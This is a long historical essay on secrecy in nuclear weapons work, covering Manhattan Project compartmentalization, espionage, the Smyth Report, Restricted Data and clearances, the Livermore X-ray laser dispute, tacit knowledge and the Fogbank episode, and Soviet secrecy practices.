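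Condon's main worry was contact with the other sites, which the colloquium did not address. The subjects that Groves barred were ones the laboratory needed in order to coordinate with Chicago and Oak Ridge. Go-betweens partly made up for this. Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Groves, told Los Alamos about research on guns at laboratories its staff could not contact directly. But a go-between is most useful when people know what to ask, and Manley had told Groves that nobody could think of all the relevant questions.

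Oppenheimer never managed to replace Condon. That summer he told Bacher that he could not go through with the job, and Bacher answered that nobody else could do it. Oppenheimer was making decisions about housing, salaries and building maintenance as well as physics, and he had never chaired a university department. A lawyer took over most of the administration in January 1944. Condon's departure was probably only part of the problem, because the laboratory was also growing much faster than planned.

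### Unsafe storage at Oak Ridge

Feynman describes a more dangerous failure of compartmentalization. The staff at Oak Ridge had trouble measuring how much uranium-235 their samples contained, and written instructions from Los Alamos did not help. Emilio Segrè, who led the radioactivity group at Los Alamos, insisted on going there himself to see the problem. The army refused at first because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place.

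When Segrè got there, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle purified uranium-235 the same way, and they said they would. He then asked whether it would explode, a possibility that had not occurred to them.

The officers in charge knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required and that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, so a chain reaction in water needs much less uranium-235 than a bomb does, perhaps a hundredth as much by Feynman's estimate. Radiation from a runaway reaction in a vat could have killed the people nearby, though the reaction would not have been a nuclear explosion like the one at Hiroshima.

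Oppenheimer had two groups at Los Alamos calculate how much material could safely be stored together, and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with the answers. Feynman found the plant in a worse state than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes piled up in one room, but there were more on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so the contents of two rooms can be dangerous together even if each is safe by itself.

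A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining them. Feynman thought people could not follow the rules unless they understood the reasons for them. On Oppenheimer's instructions, he told the colonel that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought it over for five minutes and agreed. Feynman then explained how neutrons behave, and the engineers set up groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

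The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that Feynman went to Oak Ridge to help with safety, and Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* places the visit at the Y-12 plant in 1944. Feynman's claim that the plant would otherwise have blown up is harder to check, and he liked to tell a good story. Even so, the hazard shows a basic weakness of need-to-know. Someone has to decide what each person needs to know, and here the people deciding did not understand enough physics to see that the storage staff needed to know some too.

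### The computing group

Secrecy also affected how hard and how well people worked. The army had recruited clever young men with engineering ability and sent them to Los Alamos to run calculations on IBM punched-card machines. Nobody told them what the numbers meant. When Feynman took over the group, it had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to explain the project to them. They then began working at night without supervision, invented better methods, and finished nine problems in the next three months.

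This is a ninefold increase, from one problem every three months to three a month. Feynman gives all the credit to the explanation, which clearly helped, but the ninefold figure overstates how much it did on its own, because other things had changed too. The previous head had been neglecting the group while he played with the machines. The new methods also included running two or three problems through the machines at once, which raised the total without speeding up any single problem. The young men invented some of these methods themselves, and probably would not have done so without knowing what the calculation was for.

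Feynman had a similar experience before Los Alamos opened, when his group at Princeton sent him to Chicago to learn about each team's work. One man described a problem that had held his team up for three months. Feynman suggested another approach, and they solved it in half an hour. He calls this luck, but a scientist from another site could be lucky in this way only if someone let him in and told him about the problem.

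### The turn to implosion, 1944

Los Alamos faced its greatest technical crisis in the summer of 1944. The simplest atomic bomb is a gun that fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, so that together they can sustain a chain reaction. If a stray neutron starts the reaction before the pieces are fully together, the bomb blows itself apart and releases little energy.

Suppose stray neutrons appear at an average rate *r*, the pieces take a time *t* to come together, and any neutron in that time will start the reaction. The chance that none appears is then e⁻ʳᵗ. If *rt* is 0.1, the bomb works about nine times in ten, but if *rt* is 3, only about one time in twenty. So if the rate of stray neutrons rises thirtyfold, the pieces must come together thirty times faster to keep the same odds.

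The first plutonium samples at Los Alamos came from cyclotrons, which could make only tiny amounts. That summer the first plutonium from a reactor arrived. It had absorbed far more neutrons, which had turned some of it into plutonium-240, an isotope that splits spontaneously and releases neutrons of its own. Plutonium from full-scale production would release so many stray neutrons that no gun the laboratory could build would bring two pieces together fast enough. The much faster alternative was implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes the plutonium inwards from all sides. David Hawkins, who had joined the laboratory as an administrator and wrote the first volume of its official history, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), thought implosion "the only hope, and from current evidence a not very good one".

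In August Oppenheimer moved the work on implosion from the ordnance division to two new ones. Bacher's division studied how the material behaved as it collapsed, and George Kistiakowsky's developed the explosives. Eleven months later the laboratory successfully tested an implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert.

Free exchange inside the laboratory probably made this reorganisation easier. Implosion combined nuclear physics, explosives, fluid dynamics and computing, and Oppenheimer could move people between these fields because many of them already knew the overall problem. He also ran the laboratory by discussion. When William Parsons, the naval captain in charge of ordnance, asked for more authority, Oppenheimer said he did not have that authority himself. He would not make any decision that competent people in the laboratory did not support, and he expected Parsons to consult them before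 making his own decisions.

It is less clear that the colloquium made much difference. The historian David Kaiser says in the museum's programme that the project could not have succeeded without it, and Diven recalls that people from unrelated groups often came up with important ideas there. Hawkins, writing in 1946 and 1947, thought the colloquium did less to provide information than to maintain a "sense of common effort and responsibility". In his account of the turn to implosion, he does not credit the colloquium with any contribution. Division and group leaders also exchanged information in a separate coordinating council, and the rest of the scientists could talk to whomever they liked. Everyday conversation is therefore a better argument for openness at Los Alamos than the weekly colloquium.

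The laboratory had also spent months on a plutonium gun that could not work, despite its free discussion. Its scientists had feared that plutonium-240 would be a problem, but they could not measure it until a reactor had made some. Openness could only help them respond once they had the measurement.

### Spies and loose talk

Groves had good reason to worry about the open laboratory. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came with the British mission, gave the Soviet Union detailed information on the design of the bomb. So did Theodore Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. Neither knew the other was a spy. Soviet engineers copied the American implosion design for their first bomb, which they tested in 1949. Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved them.

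Tighter compartments would have kept some of this from the spies, but probably not the core of it. Fuchs worked on the theory of implosion and needed to know a good deal about the design to do his job. Stricter rules might have left Hall with less to tell. That would have mattered because the Soviets worried that American intelligence was feeding them false information, and a second source helped reassure them. A stricter background check might have kept Fuchs out altogether, since he had been an active Communist in Germany, but the project urgently needed physicists and could not be selective.

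Compartments did not stop espionage elsewhere in the project either. Russell McNutt passed on plans of the Oak Ridge plant, where most people knew very little. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets part of a bomb's trigger mechanism, even though the rules would have kept him out of the colloquium. He could give away only what he knew, which is an argument for compartments, but what a technician knows can be valuable too.

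Tighter rules might have protected some information, but they would have harmed the project considerably. Bacher would probably have left, and others might have gone with him. The computing group would have kept working with numbers it did not understand. The explosives and plutonium groups would have had to send more of their questions through officers, just when implosion required them to work closely together. The uranium gun was a simpler design and might not have suffered much, but the plutonium bomb could easily have been late.

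Indiscretion was much more common than spying. From September 1943, the project's security staff investigated more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaked information, according to the official history described in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. They also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, which they contrasted with the infinitely greater power of God. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Employees who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act.

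These figures are weak evidence of whether compartments worked, because they cover the whole project and do not compare open sites with closed ones. A high count can result from either careless staff or diligent investigators. The figures are also a poor guide to the worst leaks, since British and American intelligence did not identify Fuchs until 1949.

The official history says that people kept quiet mainly out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, not fear of the law. That seems right for most of the staff. Shared loyalty can discourage careless talk very effectively, but it does not bind someone whose loyalty lies elsewhere. This explains why the norm failed with Hall, who told his Soviet contact that the Soviet Union was the only country the world could trust with such a weapon.

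### Debate over using the bomb

Scientists could discuss how to build the bomb at the colloquium, but compartments made it hard for them to debate whether to use it. Leo Szilard described part of this problem in a September 1942 memorandum to his colleagues at the Metallurgical Laboratory. He wrote that responsibility passed from the president down through a chain of officials until each scientist had only a particular task. In his view, scientists could either do their duty and lead a pleasant life, or accept that the people who had started the work were responsible for how the government used it. At the time, he was mostly worried that the work was going too slowly.

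By 1945 Germany was no longer a threat, and some of the Chicago scientists were considering the bomb's use against Japan. In June a committee under the physicist James Franck sent a report to the War Department. The Franck report argued that a surprise attack would damage international trust in the United States and set off a nuclear arms race. It recommended that the government first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other countries in an uninhabited place. The committee could not publish the report or show it to anyone outside the project.

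In July Szilard organised a petition. It asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to consider his moral responsibilities before deciding. Seventy people at the Metallurgical Laboratory signed it. Because the subject was secret, they sent it through official channels, which ran through Groves's office. Truman apparently did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

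Some of the argument reached the government despite the secrecy. In June a panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence considered a demonstration and reported that they could not propose one likely to end the war. An open debate might well have reached the same conclusion. But the government heard from only a handful of scientists, and members of Congress and the public could not take part because they did not know there was anything to debate. Smyth acknowledged in his official history that military security had given them no chance to discuss such questions.

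### The Smyth Report

The government released that history, which became known as the Smyth Report, on the weekend of 11–12 August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves had commissioned it from Henry Smyth in advance. It described the laboratories, the production sites and the basic physics of the bomb, which the project had spent three years hiding.

The report's supporters wanted to release it because citizens could not judge atomic policy without some knowledge of the subject. They also expected the Soviet Union to find out most of the contents fairly easily. Groves favored release because he feared that scientists would start disclosing things piecemeal and that their quarrels would end up in Congress. Reporters were already asking questions, and tens of thousands of people who had worked on the project knew part of the answer. The report set a clear limit, since former employees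 could repeat what was in it but had to keep quiet about the rest.

Critics thought the report gave away too much, and they were at least partly right. Groves mainly wanted to protect technical details, but a general outline can save a rival a great deal of time. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for thousands of new workers. They learned from it how large the effort had to be and which methods deserved attention. They could also guess that any method the report did not mention had probably failed. Their spies supplied some of the details that Smyth had left out.

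That autumn Congress considered the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic research under strict government control. Oppenheimer supported it halfheartedly. He accepted that some enforced secrecy was necessary, TIME reported, but he told Congress that total control should not be the pattern for the future. The bill failed, but the next year Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which kept nuclear weapons information secret by law.

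## American weapons laboratories after 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Manhattan Project's secrecy permanent. It moved the bomb program from the army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons work later passed to the Department of Energy. Los Alamos continued to design weapons, and in 1952 the government opened a second design laboratory at Livermore, California. The physicists of 1940 and 1943 had accepted secrecy for the length of the war, but their successors joined institutions where it had no planned end, and some stayed for their whole careers.

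### Restricted Data

The act created Restricted Data, a category for nuclear weapons information that is secret from the start. Unlike most other secrets, this information has no release date and stays secret until the government decides otherwise. Congress kept this rule when it rewrote the act in 1954, and it applies even to people who have never held a clearance. Galison points out that if he thought of a new way to channel X-rays inside a hydrogen bomb and wrote it down, a strict reading of the law would forbid him to possess the page.

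Classifiers distinguish between "subjective" and "objective" secrets. A subjective secret, such as the hour of a parachute drop, is short, easy to understand and worthless once the soldiers have landed. An objective secret is a fact about nature or a technical process, such as the number of neutrons that a splitting uranium nucleus releases. It can stay useful for decades, which probably helps to explain why Restricted Data has no expiry date. But anyone with enough skill and equipment, including a rival, can discover it without stealing it.

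The government released nuclear information in small pieces. In 1950 a physicist could say in public that a neutron hitting plutonium-239 might produce a gamma ray, but not how likely this was. The price of highly enriched uranium, about $25,000 a kilogram, was secret until 1955, presumably because a price gives some idea of how a product is made. In 1946 officials released the basic physics of electromagnetic separation, one of the methods used to enrich uranium at Oak Ridge, and by 1952 they had released the design and performance of individual units. Galison writes that the main remaining secret was the label connecting the documents with the Oak Ridge plant.

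The rule is different for new methods of separating isotopes, because industry also has an interest in them. Such a method remains unclassified until it shows "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of bomb material. It then becomes Restricted Data, so an inventor can lose the right to discuss a process at about the time it begins to work.

This secrecy is also hard to challenge in court. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter written for the Department of Energy's classifiers, explains that the Freedom of Information Act has separate exemptions for information classified under a president's order and information protected by statute. Restricted Data falls under the second. In cases about other information protected by statute, judges have examined refusals less closely than they do under the first exemption, although courts have begun to apply the same standard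 to both. The government can still release Restricted Data when it needs to. It declassified some in 1951 to prosecute Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for conspiring to spy for the Soviet Union.

Employees learn what they have to protect by consulting classification guides, which list the secret features of a project. Galison describes the Defense Department's instructions for writing these guides. The writer first establishes what is already known, including unpublished work abroad, which he has to ask the intelligence services about. He then works out what the United States gains from secrecy, which might be keeping a lead in manufacturing or concealing that the government is interested in a subject at all. Writing a guide takes real understanding of the science, and a good guide is close to a list of what a rival would most like to know.

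### The clearance as a condition of employment

Debra Rosenthal interviewed scientists at Los Alamos and at Sandia, a New Mexico laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of weapons. The Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group, reproduces passages from her 1990 book in *Working with Secrets*. All regular staff, including technicians, needed a Q clearance, which usually took up to six months to obtain after hiring. It gave them access to confidential and secret data, but to see top-secret information they also had to show a need to know.

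A government can discipline scientists by withdrawing their clearances, without prosecuting them. A scientist who loses clearance can no longer read the documents, attend the meetings or talk to former colleagues about the work.

The whole profession saw J. Robert Oppenheimer lose his security clearance. After the war he became one of the government's chief advisers on atomic weapons, and in 1949 he advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953 and held a hearing the next spring. The charges combined his opposition to the hydrogen bomb with his old Communist associations, most of which the army had known about when it cleared him in 1943. Edward Teller, who had campaigned for the bomb, testified that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands. In June 1954 the commission voted four to one against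 restoring the clearance.

The majority cited defects of character, including lies Oppenheimer had told wartime security officers, so his technical advice alone does not explain the result. But a scientist reading the charges could reasonably conclude that the authorities might hold his own unwelcome advice against him. Oppenheimer remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton but lost his influence on nuclear policy because he could no longer see the information it depended on.

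### How recruits learned secrecy

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied how scientists at Livermore became weapons designers. According to MIT News, he had been an anti-nuclear activist, but a Livermore scientist impressed him in a debate at a local high school, and he moved to Livermore in 1987 to begin fieldwork. He spent two and a half years on the fieldwork, which led to his book *Nuclear Rites*. *Inside the Bomb Factory* (MIT Technology Review, 1997) describes secrecy as central to the book.

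In a review of Gusterson's *Nuclear Rites*, Yee (1998) says that Gusterson treats the Q clearance as a rite of passage. Investigators look into a recruit's life for months while he waits to see the secret work he joined to do. Simmel would have recognised this as an initiation. The clearance admits the recruit to a group that outsiders cannot join just by being good at physics.

After that, the norm depends on small daily acts. A scientist at Sandia told Rosenthal that when he had highly classified papers on his desk, he had to carry them under his arm to the bathroom. Infractions included closing a safe with the dial left on the last number of the combination, keeping a radio with a built-in tape recorder in the office, and doing classified work on an unshielded computer, because an enemy might pick up its electronic signals and decode them. Sandia dismissed people after three infractions.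 The rules also covered conversation at home, since a spouse without a clearance has no more right to classified information than a stranger.

In the passage that LASG quotes, Gusterson finds that scientists differed widely in how they interpreted the rules and that the laboratory applied them unevenly. Secrecy still tended to set the scientists apart as a privileged but rather isolated elite, make them loyal to the group, and place them under a vague surveillance that some came to carry out on themselves. This is close to what turns a rule into a norm, and it did not require much enthusiasm for the rules. Rosenthal's interviewees found them irritating, and one called them "a pain in the ass".

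Pride in belonging to an elite may better explain why people stayed than why they came. A laboratory administrator who later joined the anti-nuclear movement told Gusterson that most employees needed work and took a well-paid job without thinking much about its morality. That account is compatible with Gusterson's argument, in another extract from LASG, that the laboratory changed people after they arrived and shaped what they feared and what excited them.

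### Careers and credit

Scientists who publish can take their reputations to other employers, but weapons scientists could not list classified projects on a public résumé. Rosenthal's interviewees knew that this made it harder to change jobs. One man told her, "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave." Some academic scientists refused to send preprints, the early copies of papers that researchers use to keep up with their field, to anyone who did classified research. A Los Alamos scientist remembered his doctoral adviser warning him that he would be lost to civilization.

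This makes the threat of losing a clearance stronger, because a designer who loses it after twenty years has little work to show anyone else. The laboratories also had no promise of eventual publication like the one Breit's committee made in 1940. Most of the scientists Rosenthal met said they regretted that their secret research did nothing to advance their disciplines.

Colleagues inside a laboratory can still know who did what. The plutonium bomb of 1945 was sometimes called the "Christy gadget", after Robert Christy, who proposed its solid core. But MacKenzie argues in *Knowing Machines* that even this bomb was the product of a complex organisation, not of individuals. He and Graham Spinardi, a fellow sociologist at Edinburgh, interviewed weapons designers, whose work had become more routine by the 1980s. Some people in the laboratories found it bureaucratic or even dull. Individuals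 therefore had less to be known for, even among people cleared to know about their work.

### Checking secret work

A young weapons designer at Los Alamos told Rosenthal, "There's no peer review of the work that's done here." He believed that people could do very bad technical work without anyone noticing, and that his colleagues mistook the physics of 1955 for the state of the art. He was unhappy and hoped to leave, so he may have exaggerated, but other scientists at both laboratories told Rosenthal they felt cut off from mainstream research.

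The usual answer to this complaint is that the two design laboratories reviewed each other. A rival laboratory has its own cleared experts and computer models, and more reason to look for mistakes than a colleague at the same laboratory, so it can catch errors that one team has overlooked. It is less likely to challenge an assumption that both laboratories share, or a claim that brings money to both.

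In May 1993 the directors of the weapons laboratories came to Washington to argue that they needed more nuclear tests to be sure of the stockpile. Both design laboratories would have benefited from more tests, so Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, could not count on their rivalry to help her judge the case. She invited three physicists who favoured a test ban to argue with the directors in front of her. One of them, Ray Kidder, worked at Livermore himself. Another, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, received a security clearance in a single day, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. An outside critic could evidently gain access quickly, but only because a senior official wanted to hear from one.

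Until 1992 the designers also had nuclear tests, which could reveal errors that no colleague had caught. If a bomb produced half the expected yield, the designer's prediction was wrong, whether or not anyone else had read his report. But a test can correct a claim only if the instruments measure the right thing and the results reach the people who rely on them. Both the measurements and the reporting of results became problems in the dispute over the X-ray laser.

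### The X-ray laser dispute

An X-ray laser would turn part of the energy of a nuclear explosion into narrow beams that could destroy missiles in flight. Livermore was developing one under the name Excalibur, and the work became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. Hoke recounts in *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath* that Livermore carried out an underground test in December 1983, which met its immediate objectives.

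Teller, who had helped found Livermore, wrote to the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, on 22 December. He said three measured factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who ran nuclear design at Livermore, thought this premature. Six days later he drafted a letter that changed the phrase to "solid qualitative agreement". He also wrote that many physics questions remained open and that nobody had established a military use for the laser. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send the letter, and he did not.

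The dispute became public, and a congressman asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to investigate. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) is the most useful account, partly because it does not fully support either side. "Quantitative" agreement meant that a result was close to the prediction, and "qualitative" agreement that it was less close, but GAO found no consensus on how close a result had to be to count as quantitative. On 13 January 1984 Woodruff himself sent Keyworth and other officials a memorandum in which he described two of Teller's three factors as in "excellent quantitative agreement", but added that the laboratory needed more data before it could judge whether a weapon was feasible. Teller, a theorist, thought the test had answered the basic scientific question and that only engineering was left.

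The disagreement grew a year later. Livermore theorists had thought of a much brighter design, Super-Excalibur. Teller described it in letters to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. He told Nitze that a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the whole Soviet force of land-based missiles, if the Soviet Union launched them within the device's field of view. No one had tested the concept in a nuclear explosion.

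In a draft reply to Nitze, Woodruff wrote that Livermore lacked the understanding and data to put figures on such a weapon, and that getting close to it was "Not impossible, but very unlikely." At current funding, he wrote, even the original Excalibur would not reach its planned brightness that century. With about $150 million more a year, it could do so in the foreseeable future, but a complete weapon would then take more years and several billion dollars.

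Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send the letter. He told GAO that he did not disagree with Woodruff's technical comments. He objected to Woodruff asking an arms negotiator for money when the laboratory's budget went through the Department of Energy. He also thought that Teller had included plenty of qualifiers and had not contradicted any law of physics. At Batzel's suggestion, Woodruff made his case to Nitze in a two-hour, in-person briefing, but left nothing in writing. Woodruff never met McFarlane, and did not write to him because he assumed that Batzel would object to that too.

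In April 1985 Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA. Woodruff objected that Wood overstated both the energy and the efficiency that tests had achieved. Most of the Livermore scientists who gave GAO an opinion thought Wood's figures matched the results the laboratory had at the time. Livermore later found those results were wrong and corrected the briefing that summer. Woodruff reached most of the people who had received copies, but he could not get a meeting with Casey. He resigned as associate director that October, and in 1987 he filed a grievance alleging that Batzel had then retaliated against him.

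GAO concluded that Livermore's official representatives, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those he criticised. For example, the laboratory had told a White House panel in 1982 and 1983 that Excalibur could reach its goal within Teller's time frame. Those estimates depended on funding that the programme never received. GAO also asked scientists who knew the programme about Teller's and Wood's claims, and found no general agreement. Most of those who gave an opinion said only that Super-Excalibur was conceivable or not impossible within a few years. George Miller, Woodruff's successor, said that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not in 1988.

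These findings do not show that Teller was right, because GAO used the laboratory's official statements as its standard without checking them and did not judge whether either side's information was correct. It did establish that the official statements were optimistic too. Representative Pete Stark called the investigation inaccurate and biased and asked GAO to retract its report. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*, GAO stood by the report.

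The Department of Energy had already commissioned two inquiries of its own, carried out by George Dacey, a former president of Sandia, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. They found Teller and Wood optimistic but said that the two men had spoken as individuals. The officials who had received the claims told Foster that they did not feel misled, and that other experts promoted visionary technologies in much the same way. Dacey thought that Batzel had acted within his authority, but that the record would have been more complete if more of Woodruff's views had been in writing. Dacey and Foster's experience qualified them to judge the work, but it also shows how few people with the necessary knowledge came from outside the laboratories.

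Rivalry between laboratories seems to have done little to restrain the official estimates. In May 1984 staff from Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia wrote in a joint programme plan that Excalibur could reach its goal in the foreseeable future. Los Alamos may have been more critical elsewhere, but here it helped ask for support. Livermore did correct its faulty test results, and Woodruff and Miller disagreed openly with Teller inside the laboratory, but these internal checks did more to correct the physics than to correct what senior officials heard about it.

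Secrecy does not explain all of this. Batzel's reasons concerned budgets and how he expected officials to read Teller's letters, and a director at an open laboratory might have given the same reasons. But in open research, Woodruff could have published his criticism, and physicists elsewhere could have examined the data. Because this work was classified, only cleared people could read the letters. Even GAO's public report replaces Teller's time estimates with vague phrases in brackets, so outside readers cannot tell how optimistic he was.

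Some information did get out. Members of Congress asked whether faulty instruments had produced inaccurate data, and GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) traced those questions to a press account. In February 1986 a House committee asked Batzel whether any data supported the desk-sized weapon. He said none did at that stage, and later told GAO that none refuted it either. The United States never built an X-ray laser weapon.

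### Tacit knowledge

Classifying a report protects only what someone has written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not put into words or symbols, and perhaps cannot. A weapons designer acquires it by working with people who already have it.

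The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that bomb design depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important but limited sense be "uninvented". A later generation would have to reinvent much of the bomb, even if it had the old documents.

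Part of their evidence comes from wartime Los Alamos. The basic idea of an atomic bomb was in place by the spring of 1943, when Robert Serber explained it to the first recruits in five lectures. Eugene Wigner had told Teller not to bother joining, because putting a bomb together would be easy once the plutonium was available. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff.

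Most of the extra work was on things that had looked like practical details. No existing military gun could fire pieces of uranium together fast enough, so the laboratory designed a new one. It hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at handling tiny samples. Explosives for implosion had to keep their shape and have no cracks or bubbles, which no previous use had required. When the theorists began to treat implosion too formally, Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid motion, supplied much of the physical intuition they lacked.

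By the 1980s designers had the world's fastest computers, and their programs, which they called codes, ran to as many as a million lines. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the codes were still approximations. One said that a code explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. A prediction counted as pretty good if the actual energy of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it.

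Designers adjusted the codes to fit past tests, and used a new code only after it had reproduced earlier results. But a test mostly measures the combined effect of everything that happens in a very short time. A code might make the first stage of an explosion 20 per cent too strong and a later loss of energy too large by the same amount. These errors can cancel out, so the total looks right until a new design changes one of them. Designers said that codes sometimes gave the right answer for reasons they did not understand, so someone still had to judge when to trust the result.

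Meanwhile, the ideas were becoming public. In 1946 a high-school physics teacher used the Smyth Report to calculate the size of an atomic bomb. In the late 1970s the government tried and failed to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. A student then found a detailed report on the bomb's design, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. By the late 1980s an illustrated coffee-table book discussed such designs. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, this was less dangerous than it looks, because readers did not also gain the skill needed to build a bomb.

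Their argument is weaker for relying largely on interviews with designers, who had an interest in saying that their judgement and nuclear tests were indispensable. The laboratories' directors used much the same reasoning when they asked O'Leary for more tests. Still, the growth of Los Alamos from 43 planned places to thousands of staff is evidence that does not depend on opinions from the 1980s.

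The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Gusterson (2005) describes how many experienced designers then retired, while those who remained used simulations to teach a new generation to maintain weapons it could not test. The laboratories needed to pass on tacit knowledge without testing, which had produced most of it.

### Fogbank

The weapons complex learned how easily it could lose such knowledge when it tried to make more Fogbank, a material used in the W76 submarine missile warhead. The plant at Oak Ridge had made Fogbank in the 1980s. In 2000 the government began a programme to extend the W76's life and found that it could not readily make more of the material. Arms Control Wonk (2008) quotes the head of the company that ran the plant as saying that a material's composition, use and manufacturing process were all classified. Jeffrey Lewis, who writes the blog, believes the material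 was Fogbank.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons programme, had kept few records of the process. Almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The production facilities had closed in the 1990s, and workers had dismantled all but a small pilot plant.

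NNSA knew that making Fogbank again was one of the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new facility early enough to allow two years of practice, to use the pilot plant in the meantime, and to look for an alternative material that was easier to make. But the new facility opened about a year late, partly because NNSA and its contractor disagreed about safety rules. In 2003 NNSA moved the pilot plant's funding to other weapons, and work there stopped until the next year. NNSA had already abandoned the alternative material in 2000, because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again.

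In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million.

| What the money paid for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the Fogbank production problems | $22 million |
| Developing an alternative material | $23 million |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited | $24 million |

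NNSA said in a statement, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), that it had never lost the recipe, although the retirements had made it harder to restart production. It had been producing the material successfully since the spring of 2008. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that engineers at Oak Ridge had repeatedly failed over several years to reproduce the component. Both accounts can be true, because a recipe is explicit knowledge, and NNSA may have had one without having anyone who could make it work.

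The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that GAO's findings showed bad management rather than a decline in expertise. The findings support much of that argument. The new facility's opening was delayed almost exactly as long as the warhead, and better planning would have given the staff more time to relearn the process. But they had to relearn it because the records were poor and the experienced people had left.

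GAO does not mention secrecy in its explanation of the loss. The plant could have kept full records in a safe despite classification, and classification did not cause the staff to retire. A company that closed the only factory for an unclassified product could have the same problem. NNSA eventually got help from commercial firms, so secrecy did not exclude all outsiders.

Secrecy probably made the lost knowledge harder to recover. An ordinary industrial material may have several manufacturers, a technical literature and former employees who can discuss it freely. When Oak Ridge stopped making Fogbank, there was no open body of knowledge to consult. This is an inference from how classification works, and nobody has estimated how much of the $69 million was due to secrecy.

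NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, which discusses an article in Los Alamos's weapons journal, sums up the technical problem as an impurity. If the original workers never knew that the impurity mattered, they could not have recorded this or taught it to a successor, whatever the classification rules. But if the process had been public, another laboratory might have tried to copy it, failed, and discovered that the impurity mattered while some of those workers were still there to ask.

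## Secret research in the Soviet Union

In the Soviet Union, secrecy rules applied in ordinary offices, factories and libraries as well as weapons laboratories, so even scientists who never worked on a weapon had to follow them. Soviet physicists designed and tested a hydrogen bomb under these rules in about five years. Reactor designers working in the same system left a known flaw uncorrected, and the flaw probably contributed to the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant.

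### Habits of an underground party

The Communist Party set the rules for secrecy and modelled them on its own practice before the revolution of 1917, when the Bolsheviks were an underground party that had to conceal its work. They called this practice *konspiratsiia* and kept it up once they were in power. *Accounting for Secrets*, by the economic historian Harrison (2013), cites a party resolution of 1927 that restricted secret matters to people who absolutely needed to know them. In 1950 a senior party official declared, "All our work is secret." Later officials did not always know where the rules came from. According to Harrison's later book, *Secret Leviathan*, the historian Sheila Fitzpatrick found an instruction from the early 1930s about "conspiratorial documents" in a provincial archive in 1990, and the phrase was new to the archive's director.

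Every Soviet enterprise had a *first department*, an office that looked after its secret papers. Party members staffed it, and the state security service, later called the KGB, supervised it. Harrison dates these departments to the 1920s. Siddiqi (2023), in *The materiality of secrets*, describes a 47-page manual of March 1948 that set out how they should work in every workplace. Most of the manual's sections dealt with where documents could be and who could handle them. Siddiqi argues that once information was typed, officials cared more about the sheet of paper than about the information.

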